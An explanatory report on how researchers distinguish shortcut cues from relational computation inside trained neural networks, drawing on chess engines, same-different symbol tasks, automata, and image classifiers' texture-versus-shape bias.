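# How to Tell Shortcuts from Relational Computation inside Trained Neural Networks

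## The problem, and the parts of a network it concerns

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, and quite different rules can score equally well. Suppose a network receives a chess position and must output whether the side to move can capture the enemy queen. It may trace lines of attack across the board, checking that a piece moves in the right way, that its path to the queen is clear, and that it is free to move, which a piece shielding its own king often is not. Or it may output yes because the queen stands on a square where queens are often captured.

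Tracing the lines is a relational computation, meaning that its result depends on how the pieces relate to one another. Reading the square relies on a cue that tends to occur with the right answer, which makes it a shortcut.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted small statistical models that used the network's internal numbers to predict with high accuracy whether a queen was open to capture. But they noted that queens are more likely to be captured on some squares than on others. They also conceded that high accuracy cannot show whether the models detect the concept itself or a confounder, something else in the network that is correlated with it.

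### Why a high score does not settle it

Developers usually set aside some of their examples before training and score the network on them afterwards. This detects a network that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that reads the queen's square, because the held-out positions come from the same source as the training positions and queens fall on the same squares in both. McGrath and colleagues make the same point about their own held-out data, which could confirm only that a confounder carries over to new positions.

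In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear in the other corners, so it had learned the shapes' position rather than their appearance. A rule based on shape would also have passed the test with the original layout, as would a rule that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

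The ordinary test is weak at separating two rules that rarely disagree. If they give different answers on a fraction ε of ordinary positions, their accuracies differ by at most ε. If they disagree on one position in a thousand, a test of a thousand positions has a 37% chance of including none where they disagree. In real chess, a network that used only the queen's square would be wrong far more often than that. But a network can add up many weak cues, such as the square, the number of enemy pieces nearby and the stage of the game, and a good enough sum may give wrong answers on very few test positions.

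Networks with similar scores can also disagree on a fair number of examples. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks whose members had different training histories, followed by the same long final phase. Average accuracy was 98.6% for one history and 98.5% for the other, but the members of a pair gave different answers on 2.7% of examples, more than ten times the typical gap between their scores.

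Even a perfect score doesn't show how a network computes its answers. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether a string of zeros and ones has so far contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100%. It then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the task, judged by a fixed threshold, and found two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences don't imply that any of the networks uses a shortcut, but the scores could not have revealed them.

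### The parts of a network

A network computes in stages called **layers**. Each layer uses the numbers produced by the previous layer to compute new ones, called **activations**. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each board position. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each ends with 256 activations for every square of the board, or 16,384 in all. If the network computes that the queen can be captured, that result must be represented somewhere in the activations.

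AlphaZero's layers consist of **convolutions**. A convolution computes each square's new activations from that square and its immediate neighbours, a 3×3 patch, and applies the same weights everywhere on the board. A signal from a bishop on a1 needs seven convolutions to reach a queen on h8, seven diagonal steps away. That takes about four of AlphaZero's layers, which hold two convolutions each. McGrath and colleagues point out that the earliest layers can therefore reveal a capture only where the attacker stands near the queen. But a statistical model that reads all 64 squares at once can pick up the queen's location from the first layer. A network's design also limits which shortcuts it can take. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, unlike the plain one they trained, could not have sorted stars from moons by location.

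Many newer chess networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. The most important one for this report is in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers, which treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a word or word fragment. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) replaced a convolutional network in Leela with a transformer of about the same size, and the engine's Elo rating, which measures chess strength, rose by over 100 points.

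In a transformer, each square has its own running list of numbers, called the **residual stream**, which has 768 entries in Jenner and colleagues' Leela. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream as the sum of the original input encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and describes it as a channel through which layers communicate. Leela's stream is not exactly this sum, because a rescaling step acts on the stream itself. A layer that detected an attack on the queen could add that result to the stream on the queen's square, and later layers could read it there.

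**Attention heads** move information between squares. For each square *i*, a head assigns a weight A<sub>ij</sub> to every square *j*, takes a vector v<sub>j</sub> of information from each, and forms the mixture Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>. It then applies a further linear step and adds the result to the stream on square *i*. One head can link a rook to a queen at the far end of the board in a single layer. Jenner and colleagues examined Leela's 360 heads and identified 22 whose weights concentrate on squares a knight's move away, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. These heads seem suited to tracing lines of attack, but they do not prove that Leela traces them, because a weight between two squares on the same line doesn't show whether a pawn stands in between.

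The other half of each transformer layer is a feed-forward network, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), which works on one square at a time. Each **MLP neuron** computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that square's stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and contributes the result to what the layer writes back. Leela has 1,024 of these neurons per layer. One might respond when a queen stands on the square and a head has just added information about an attacker, which would be part of the relation. Another might respond to a queen on that particular square whatever the rest of the board looks like, which would be the cue. Single neurons seldom have such clear meanings. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, asked three chess players to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent a meaning various parts of a newer Leela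 network had. Neurons averaged 2.05, while features extracted from the same MLP layers by a separate decomposition averaged 4.15. One feature from the decomposition of the attention layers becomes active on the enemy queen's square and draws on information from the square of one's own queen.

The network's last step is to compute the **logits**, one raw score for each possible output. In Leela, every move has a logit, which depends only on the final streams of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The logit for "rook takes queen" therefore depends on the final streams of the rook's square and the queen's square, and information from the rest of the board can affect it only by reaching one of those two streams first. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

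### Log odds

Researchers often report the effects of experiments on a network's internals as changes in **log odds**. For a probability *p*, the log odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 50% has log odds of 0. A fall of 2 in log odds divides the odds by e², or about 7.4. This lowers a probability of 50% to about 12% and one of 90% to about 55%. The probability changes much less when it starts close to 100%, so the same fall lowers 99% only to about 93%.

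Log odds suit networks because they follow the logits closely. If an experiment lowers one move's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the log odds of that move fall by exactly 2. Jenner and colleagues report that one intervention on Leela lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, which is equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%.

### What hangs on the answer

For one thing, the answer lets us predict where the network will fail. A network that traces lines of attack should cope with a queen on any square, but one that relies only on the queen's square will miss attacks on squares where queens are rarely attacked and raise false alarms on squares where they often are. Similar errors have occurred well outside board games. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans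 from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

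Even a superhuman program can misjudge rare positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a program built to find weaknesses led KataGo, a superhuman Go program, into forming a group of stones that looped round to connect to itself. It then captured the group, which a human could easily have saved. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge groups of this shape, which are normally very rare. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) attributes the misjudgement to poor handling of global information, and reports that adding attention to a convolutional network helps. This is consistent with each convolution covering only a small area of the board, but it doesn't show which rule KataGo was using to judge these groups.

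A network can also keep one ability on unusual inputs and lose another. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess transformer only on positions with the normal numbers of pieces. On ordinary test positions, all its moves were legal and 94% were among the ten best according to the chess engine Stockfish. With extra pieces on the board, such as a third white queen, 97% of its moves were still legal but only 43% were in the top ten. On extreme boards with up to fifteen knights, the figures were 90% and 14%. Crowded boards offer many good moves, which makes matching Stockfish's list harder, so the fall in quality is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Even so, what the network had learned about how pieces move carried over far better than what it had learned about choosing between moves, and the ordinary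 test did not reveal this difference.

The answer also determines how meaningful it is to claim that a network contains an algorithm. Jenner and colleagues argue that Leela considers future moves before choosing the present one. If it chose by familiar patterns that happen to agree with the result of looking ahead, "look-ahead" would not describe how Leela chooses its moves. A claim that holds on one set of inputs may also fail on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports searches for circuits, small sets of components that account for a language model's behaviour on a task, run separately on several variants of each task. Each circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. A network may even contain an algorithm but not act on its result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the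 Behavior*, found positions in which Leela arrives at the winning move in a middle layer and then plays a different one.

Researchers use three kinds of test to tell whether a network computes a relation or relies on a cue. First, they train a small model, called a probe, to read a property from the network's activations, such as whether the queen is open to capture. Second, they change the inputs to create positions that seldom occur in ordinary data, such as a safe queen on a square where queens are usually captured. Third, they intervene by altering the activations while the network is running to see whether the output changes.

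## What makes a computation relational, and what makes a rule a shortcut

To test whether a network uses relational computation or a shortcut, we need definitions of both that are precise enough to apply to a particular network. We start with the simplest relation, whether two symbols are the same, because chess is too complicated for a first example.

### Relations survive renaming

Suppose a function takes two letters and returns yes if they are the same, as in AA or QQ, and no if they differ, as in AB. Renaming the letters by any one-to-one map of the alphabet onto itself never changes the output, because identical letters stay identical and different letters stay different. AB may become QX, but never QQ. The output therefore depends only on how the two letters are related, not on which letters they are. In symbols, f(π(x), π(y)) = f(x, y) for every such renaming π.

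Only four relations between two things survive every renaming: "same", "different", the relation that always holds and the relation that never holds. The logician Alfred Tarski listed them in a 1966 lecture, published as *What are Logical Notions?* (Tarski, 1986). A renaming can turn any pair of different letters into any other such pair, so a relation that survives every renaming must hold for all unequal pairs or for none. It must also hold for all equal pairs or for none, which leaves four possibilities.

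Other relations are preserved by only some renamings. "Paris is the capital of France" becomes false if Paris is changed to Rome, unless France is also changed to Italy. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a renaming π as admissible for a task if it preserves the task's relation R, meaning that x and y stand in R exactly when π(x) and π(y) do. In chess, the natural change is to move the pieces rather than rename them. If every piece moves one file to the right and all stay on the board, a queen that could be captured still can be, but a rule based on the queen's square may well give a different answer. Anyone who claims that a network computes a relation should therefore also specify which changes to the input should leave the answer the same.

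### Separate scores cannot add up to "same"

Invariance concerns the answers and leaves open how a network gets them, but for "same" we can rule out one cheap method. Suppose a network gives each letter a score that depends only on the letter and its position, adds the two scores, and answers "same" if the total exceeds a threshold t. Call the scores u in the first position and v in the second. Two letters are enough to cause trouble:

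- AA is "same", so u(A) + v(A) > t
- BB is "same", so u(B) + v(B) > t
- AB is "different", so u(A) + v(B) ≤ t
- BA is "different", so u(B) + v(A) ≤ t

Adding the two "same" lines shows that the sum of all four scores is greater than 2t, but adding the two "different" lines shows that the same sum is at most 2t, so no choice of scores works. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a version of this proof for "different", which computer scientists call XOR. It credits the result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who published it in 1969 as a limit on single-layer networks.

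The same proof applies to lines of attack. If a rook is on a1 or b1 and the enemy queen is on a8 or b8, with nothing between them, the rook can take the queen exactly when both are on the same file. The four possible positions give the same four inequalities as before, so no sum of a score for the rook's square and a score for the queen's square gets all four right.

It can get three of them right, though, by scoring 1 for each A and 0 for each B and setting the threshold at 1.5. It then fails only on BB, so if BB makes up 1% of the test, the network's accuracy is 99%.

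One extra layer removes the obstacle. If the letters are coded as numbers x and y, one neuron can compute x − y and another y − x, each replacing negative results with zero. Their outputs add up to the distance between x and y, which is zero exactly when the letters are equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network by hand on this principle in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The comparison works because each neuron receives both letters before its nonlinear step.

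Some relations don't need such a step. To decide whether x is greater than y, a network can score the first number as x and the second as −y, then check whether the total is above zero. "Greater than" is as relational as "same", so the definition of "relational" can't require that sums of separate scores fail.

### Four symbols and a count

A slightly harder task allows a shortcut. The task is to decide whether two pairs of symbols show the same relation, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or differ in both. The answer is yes for AABB and ABCD, and no for AABC and ABCC. Psychologists have used tasks of this kind since the 1980s to study abstract thought in children and animals. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) describes a closely related task, in which a network sees a pair of objects and must pick another pair with the same relation, using objects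 that did not appear in training.

The direct method compares the two symbols in the first pair, the two in the second, and then the two results. But if the pairs never share a symbol in the training data, a network can answer correctly there by counting distinct symbols. The string has two if both pairs are equal, three if only one is, and four if neither is. The network could have one unit per symbol that switches on if the symbol occurs anywhere, count the active units, and answer yes to two or four, without comparing any two positions.

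This method does use equality in a limited way. The unit for A must respond no more strongly to two As than to one, or the count would always be four. But the count ignores the order of the letters. Rearranging AABC as ABAC leaves the count at three but changes the correct answer from no to yes.

Renaming the symbols does not expose the counting rule, because it leaves the number of distinct symbols unchanged. Tarski found that the number of members is essentially the only property of a set that every renaming preserves. This matters because researchers often train a network on some symbols and test it on others. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, describe such tasks with templates, strings of wildcards in which different wildcards stand for different symbols. The four-symbol training data follow four templates: ααββ and αβγδ,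 with the answer yes, and ααβγ and αβγγ, with the answer no. By their definition, a network generalises if it gives the right answer to any string that fits one of the templates, whatever the symbols. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer does this, given enough sufficiently varied data. The counting rule does it as well, so testing new symbols in the same four patterns cannot distinguish it from the relational rule. Four symbols can be equal or unequal to one another in fifteen patterns, and the two rules disagree on nine of the eleven that are missing from the training data.

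The two methods use different information. Everything about a four-symbol string that survives renaming is determined by six facts: whether the symbols match at each of the six pairs of positions. The direct method needs two of these facts, while the number of distinct symbols depends on all six. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that attention heads can compute such matches, and that a small change making the matches easier to access cut the training data needed for relational tasks by about a factor of ten.

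### Shortcuts and their neighbours

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on those new examples too, but fails on data that differ systematically from them. The intended solution works on both kinds of new data. They admit that what counts as the intended solution depends on who is judging. Their pictures of stars and moons gave no reason to prefer shape over position, just as the four-symbol training data give no reason to prefer comparing over counting.

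Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on three choices: the relation we care about, the ordinary source of data, and a wider range of inputs on which we also want correct answers. A shortcut agrees with the relation on nearly all inputs from the ordinary source, but gives wrong answers on inputs in the wider range where its cue doesn't match the relation. For example, counting distinct symbols is a shortcut if we want correct answers for strings like ABAC.

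A **heuristic** is a simple rule that is usually right, and it can be fully relational. "A rook can take a queen on the same open line" compares two squares and checks the path between them, but it gives the wrong answer when the rook is shielding its own king. A heuristic can also make many mistakes on ordinary data, whereas the counting rule makes none. Calling a rule a heuristic implies nothing about how it performs on any particular test.

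A **spurious feature** is a property of the input, such as the hospital's metal token in the X-rays, that is linked to the answer only by an accident of how the data came about. If a network represents the token but doesn't use it, there is a spurious feature but no shortcut. A shortcut can also rely on a feature that isn't spurious. Geirhos and colleagues point out that an elephant's skin is part of what an elephant looks like. But a network that relies on texture alone will label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

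**Memorisation** stores the answers to individual inputs, and an ordinary test normally catches it. But there are only 456,976 strings of four letters from an alphabet of 26, and a large enough network could store the answers to all of them.

### Hard cases for the definitions

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a now-famous machine that converses by looking up its answers. It would store every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party comes across as an ordinary, sensible person. At each turn, it would find a stored conversation that begins in the same way as the current one and type the next line. It would do as well as a person for an hour. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence, and that internal processing therefore matters as well as behaviour. His opponents held that internal differences are irrelevant to intelligence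 if they make no difference to actual or potential behaviour.

A complete table for the four-symbol task gives the right answer for every string of letters, so within that range it isn't a shortcut. But it doesn't compute the relation either, because its entries are independent. An engineer could corrupt the entry for AABB without affecting the one for CCDD, whereas damage to a mechanism that compares symbols would spoil thousands of answers at once. So a rule that isn't a shortcut isn't necessarily relational. The table also fails on symbols from outside the alphabet, just as Block's machine fails in the sixty-first minute. And tables soon become too large to store, since one for strings of a hundred zeros and ones would need more than 10<sup>30</sup> entries.

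*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in a different sense. An automaton reads symbols one at a time and updates an internal state after each. With two states, for example, it can track whether it has read an odd or even number of ones. The obvious way for a transformer to imitate this is to use one layer per step. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it reproduces the automaton exactly on every string of length T and its number of layers grows more slowly than T. They prove that about log T layers are always enough, because the network can merge neighbouring steps into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on, which takes seven rounds for a hundred steps. Tracking odd or even takes a single layer, in which attention adds up the ones and the MLP converts the total into "odd" or "even".

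A network that does this is never wrong up to length T, and Liu and colleagues call such solutions perfectly valid. It has found a faster algorithm, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. Trained networks are less exact. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers to imitate 19 automata on strings of length 100. The best of twenty runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton and was usually very close to perfect. On odd-or-even, however, accuracy dropped when the share of ones moved away from one half, the usual share in training, and it dropped sharply on longer strings. A recurrent network, which processes the string step by step, stayed perfect.

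The MLP had probably learned which totals are odd only for totals that appeared in training. In random strings of length 100, more than 99% of totals lie between 35 and 65, and a total of 20 or less occurs less than once in a billion strings. An incomplete version of a valid algorithm can thus be a shortcut in the ordinary sense. Where it fails depends on the intermediate quantity the network computes, which here is a running total instead of a state.

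Finally, a cue might never fail on any input that can occur. In one version of the four-symbol task that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, the first pair consists of shapes and the second of faces. The pairs cannot share a symbol, so the counting rule is always right. It would be odd to call the rule a shortcut when it never fails, even though no step in it compares the two faces. We might accept it as another correct method, much as we accept measuring a triangle's angles to check whether its sides are equal. But the limits on what can occur are often less firm than they look. Equal angles don't imply equal sides once rectangles are allowed, and the counting rule can fail once both pairs can contain shapes.

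### Does the inside matter?

On one view, whether a network computes a relation depends only on its behaviour over a wide enough range of inputs. A relation is defined by its answers, and an internal difference that never affects an answer can't cause an error. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, adopt a demanding standard of this kind. They represented each object by a list of random numbers, trained a plain network with one hidden layer to tell equal pairs from unequal ones, and tested it on objects that had never appeared in training. It needed more than a thousand examples to become nearly perfect. The training and test pairs had only the length of the lists in common, so they conclude that the networks learned equality, "or at least how to simulate that relation". A defender of the behavioural view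 would reply that a network that simulates equality on every input is computing it.

The same kind of network fails this standard if every object has its own input unit, because the weights attached to a unit that stays at zero throughout training learn nothing. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that plain networks fail in a similar way, however much data they receive.

The word "everywhere" is a problem for the behavioural view because nobody tests every input, and even a demanding test can vary the wrong thing, as the counting rule shows. Someone has to think of the right inputs and leave out those for which the relation has no answer. Geirhos and colleagues make this second requirement a condition of a good test. White noise is an unusual input for a picture classifier, but it has no correct label.

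Geiger, Harding and Icard look for the algorithm inside the network. They describe the direct method for four symbols as a circuit with three parts. One part records whether the first pair match, another records whether the second pair match, and the output part records whether those two results agree. A network implements this circuit if each part corresponds to something in the network that has the effects the circuit predicts. Researchers can check this by swapping activations between runs. A different circuit gives the same answer for every input and also has a part for the first pair. Its other part computes the final answer directly from all four symbols and passes it to the output, so no part records whether the second pair match.

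Geiger, Harding and Icard's best argument for caring about this difference is that it helps predict performance on new tasks. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the three-part method, she should succeed with shapes and arrows immediately, because only the input to one part has changed. Her past successes alone give much less reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work on language models in which finding such internal variables helped predict performance on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency. Circuits that now give all the same answers may also start to differ if training continues.

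The weak point is the meaning of "corresponds". In the rival circuit, the value of the part for the first pair equals the value of the part for the final answer exactly when the second pair match, so the missing result is present but spread over two parts. If any such redescription is allowed, the idea can't distinguish one algorithm from another. Geiger, Harding and Icard report a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. They accept this permissive notion of implementation, but argue that naming an algorithm explains little unless it helps to predict what the network does with new inputs, which contrived redescriptions are unlikely to do. That seems right, and it brings them much closer to the behavioural view than the labels suggest. We want to know how the network behaves on a wide range of inputs,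 and the algorithm is evidence about its behaviour on the ones nobody has tried.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, instead treats the difference as one of degree. The scale runs from systems that only memorise to those with a compact internal model that captures how things in their subject depend on one another and predicts well under many conditions. Most real systems fall in between. In the four-symbol task, the table of 456,976 entries clearly belongs at the bottom, but compactness alone can't rank the other two methods, because "count the distinct symbols and check for an even number" is about as short as "compare each pair, then compare the results". Only the range of conditions under which they predict well separates those two, so this scale also depends on finding the right inputs.

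A stronger argument for treating the distinction as a matter of degree is that one network can use several mechanisms at once. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models combine verbatim memory, shallow heuristics and compact circuits, and that the useful question is which of these handles a given task. They cite "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new ones right, typically while measures of its internal complexity fall.

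A network trained on the four-symbol task might likewise compare pairs when the letters are common and count when they are rare, or add up evidence from both methods. A similar question is whether many local rules added together amount to an algorithm. There is no single answer to whether such a mixture computes the relation, but we can still measure how often its output follows the relation on strings where counting gives the opposite answer.

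## Why networks take cheap cues, and whether early layers hold them

Although training rewards right answers, networks often rely on a feature that predicts the answer less reliably than another but is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's **predictivity**, how reliably it indicates the answer, from its **availability**, how easily a network can extract and use it. To predict a queen's capture in chess, for example, a network could use the queen's square, which is highly available because the input contains it directly. Whether an attacker has a clear path to the queen is much more predictive but takes several steps to work out.

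If available cues take few steps to compute, they might be readable in a network's first layers. Researchers could then look for shortcuts there, but this works only under certain conditions.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data to vary the two properties separately. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: a core feature z<sub>c</sub> and a shortcut feature z<sub>s</sub>. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean *y*μ and standard deviation 1, so its sign usually matches the label. Predictivity is the probability of a match, ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)). It rises with μ and reaches 90% when μ is 1.28.

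The network receives these features only in a mixed form, as a list of 100 numbers:

x = α<sub>c</sub>w<sub>c</sub>z<sub>c</sub> + α<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s</sub>z<sub>s</sub>

Here w<sub>c</sub> and w<sub>s</sub> are fixed random directions, and the amplification factors α set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α<sub>s</sub> makes the shortcut feature more available but no more predictive. Hermann and colleagues can also make a feature less available by first passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network, a process they call nesting.

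After training, they tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. If ŷ is the network's answer, +1 or −1, its reliance on the shortcut feature is

reliance = |mean of ŷ·sign(z<sub>s</sub>)| − |mean of ŷ·sign(z<sub>c</sub>)|

A model's reliance on the shortcut feature is 1 if its answers follow only that feature and −1 if they follow only the core feature. Some use of the shortcut feature can be statistically justified, so Hermann and colleagues subtract the best possible classifier's reliance from the model's and call the difference the shortcut bias.

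When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even when it was less predictive. Adding layers increased the bias. Linear networks had almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, and proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, however much one is amplified. A network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. By this rule, if the core feature is right 90% of the time, the network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time once the shortcut has about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification. A shortcut that is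 right 60% of the time needs about five times. These ratios are only illustrative, because the proof assumes tightly clustered classes and approximates part of the network's mathematics.

In images, making a feature larger has a similar effect to amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

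The same effect appeared in Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird itself was 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised that accuracy. A background without colour still shows land or water, so the network's reliance on the background depended on more than how well it predicted the label.

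### Measuring how early an answer settles

Researchers can't set the availability of features in ordinary photographs, so they need a way to measure it. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use **prediction depth**, a measure that Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021. They first run a set of training images through the network and store the activations at every layer. For a new image *x*, they find the 29 stored images with the most similar activations at layer *k* and take the majority label, f<sub>k</sub>(x). After doing this at each layer, they look for the first layer from which the label stays the same:

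PD(x) = min{k : f<sub>k</sub>(x) = f<sub>i</sub>(x) for all i > k}

If the majority labels in a six-layer network are dress, coat, dress, coat, coat, coat, the prediction depth is 4. The coat at layer 2 doesn't count because the label changes back at layer 3. Murali and colleagues leave the depth undefined if the vote is nearly even in any of the last three layers, which lets them apply the measure to networks still training.

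The average depth over a dataset indicates how hard the task is for the network. The average was 2.2 for telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, 3.9 for a coat from a dress, 5.0 for one handwritten Japanese character from another, and 6.8 for an aeroplane from a car.

Murali and colleagues used these tasks to build "Dominoes", images with one picture stacked on another. The network has to classify the bottom picture, and the top one is a cue that always matches the bottom picture's class in training. For example, every coat might have a 0 above it and every dress a 1. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on each combination and measured its accuracy on held-out images of the same kind, both intact and with the top half blacked out.

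| Cue on top (depth) | Task below (depth) | Validation accuracy | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Vehicle (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Vehicle (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Vehicle (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| White patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

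Every cue was perfectly predictive in training, and validation accuracy was always close to 100%. But when the cue was a digit, accuracy fell to chance once the cue was removed. When the cue was harder than the task, the networks had learned the task, and removing the cue barely lowered accuracy. That small drop also shows that blacking out half the image does little damage by itself.

The last row is less clear because its standard deviation over four runs was 20 percentage points. Murali and colleagues report that networks relied on different features depending on their random starting weights. The patch and the digits were only 1.1 layers apart in average depth, so depth seems to predict which feature a network will use only when the gap is large.

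A cue that is easy for one network to use may be useless to another. Murali and colleagues give the example of sorting digits into odd and even, with a white patch at the bottom left of every even digit and the bottom right of every odd one. A plain network can use the patch's position, but a Deep Set has to learn the digits because it processes pieces of the image separately and combines the results without regard to position.

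### Texture, shape and small windows

The best-known claim about shortcuts in vision is that image classifiers rely on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made this claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, about convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They created 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the convolutional network ResNet-50. Training the network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture uninformative, raised its figure to 81%.

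They also tested BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 whose units each receive only a small window of the image. A BagNet with a 9×9-pixel window had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. After training on the repainted photographs, the BagNet scored 10.0% on them and the full ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. A network can therefore do well on much of the ordinary ImageNet test without relating distant parts of an object.

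*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim about texture. It points out that the textures in the 2018 images included colours and bits of outline, and that they filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead reduced one kind of information at a time. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter and disrupted shape by cutting photographs into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing and 83% after the pieces of a 3×3 grid were shuffled, which mainly disrupts an object's overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes. On the 6×6 grid, a ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62%,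 while people and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, both kept 76%.

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But the 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, because by their own measurements the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing networks under the same treatment gives better evidence, and it suggests that training strongly affects which features a network uses.

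In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2018 score, which divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The 2018 score remains in use, for example in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

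Kim and colleagues made separate images of shapes and textures. They scored each kind by the average of 1/r, where *r* is the rank of the correct category among all the network's outputs. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, whereas its texture preference on the old test was 0.77. However, the new images never put the two cues in conflict. The shapes and textures also come from different categories, which Kim and colleagues chose because shape or texture alone identifies each one well. The 0.49 therefore measures how well the network can use texture alone relative to shape alone, not which cue decides its answer when the two conflict.

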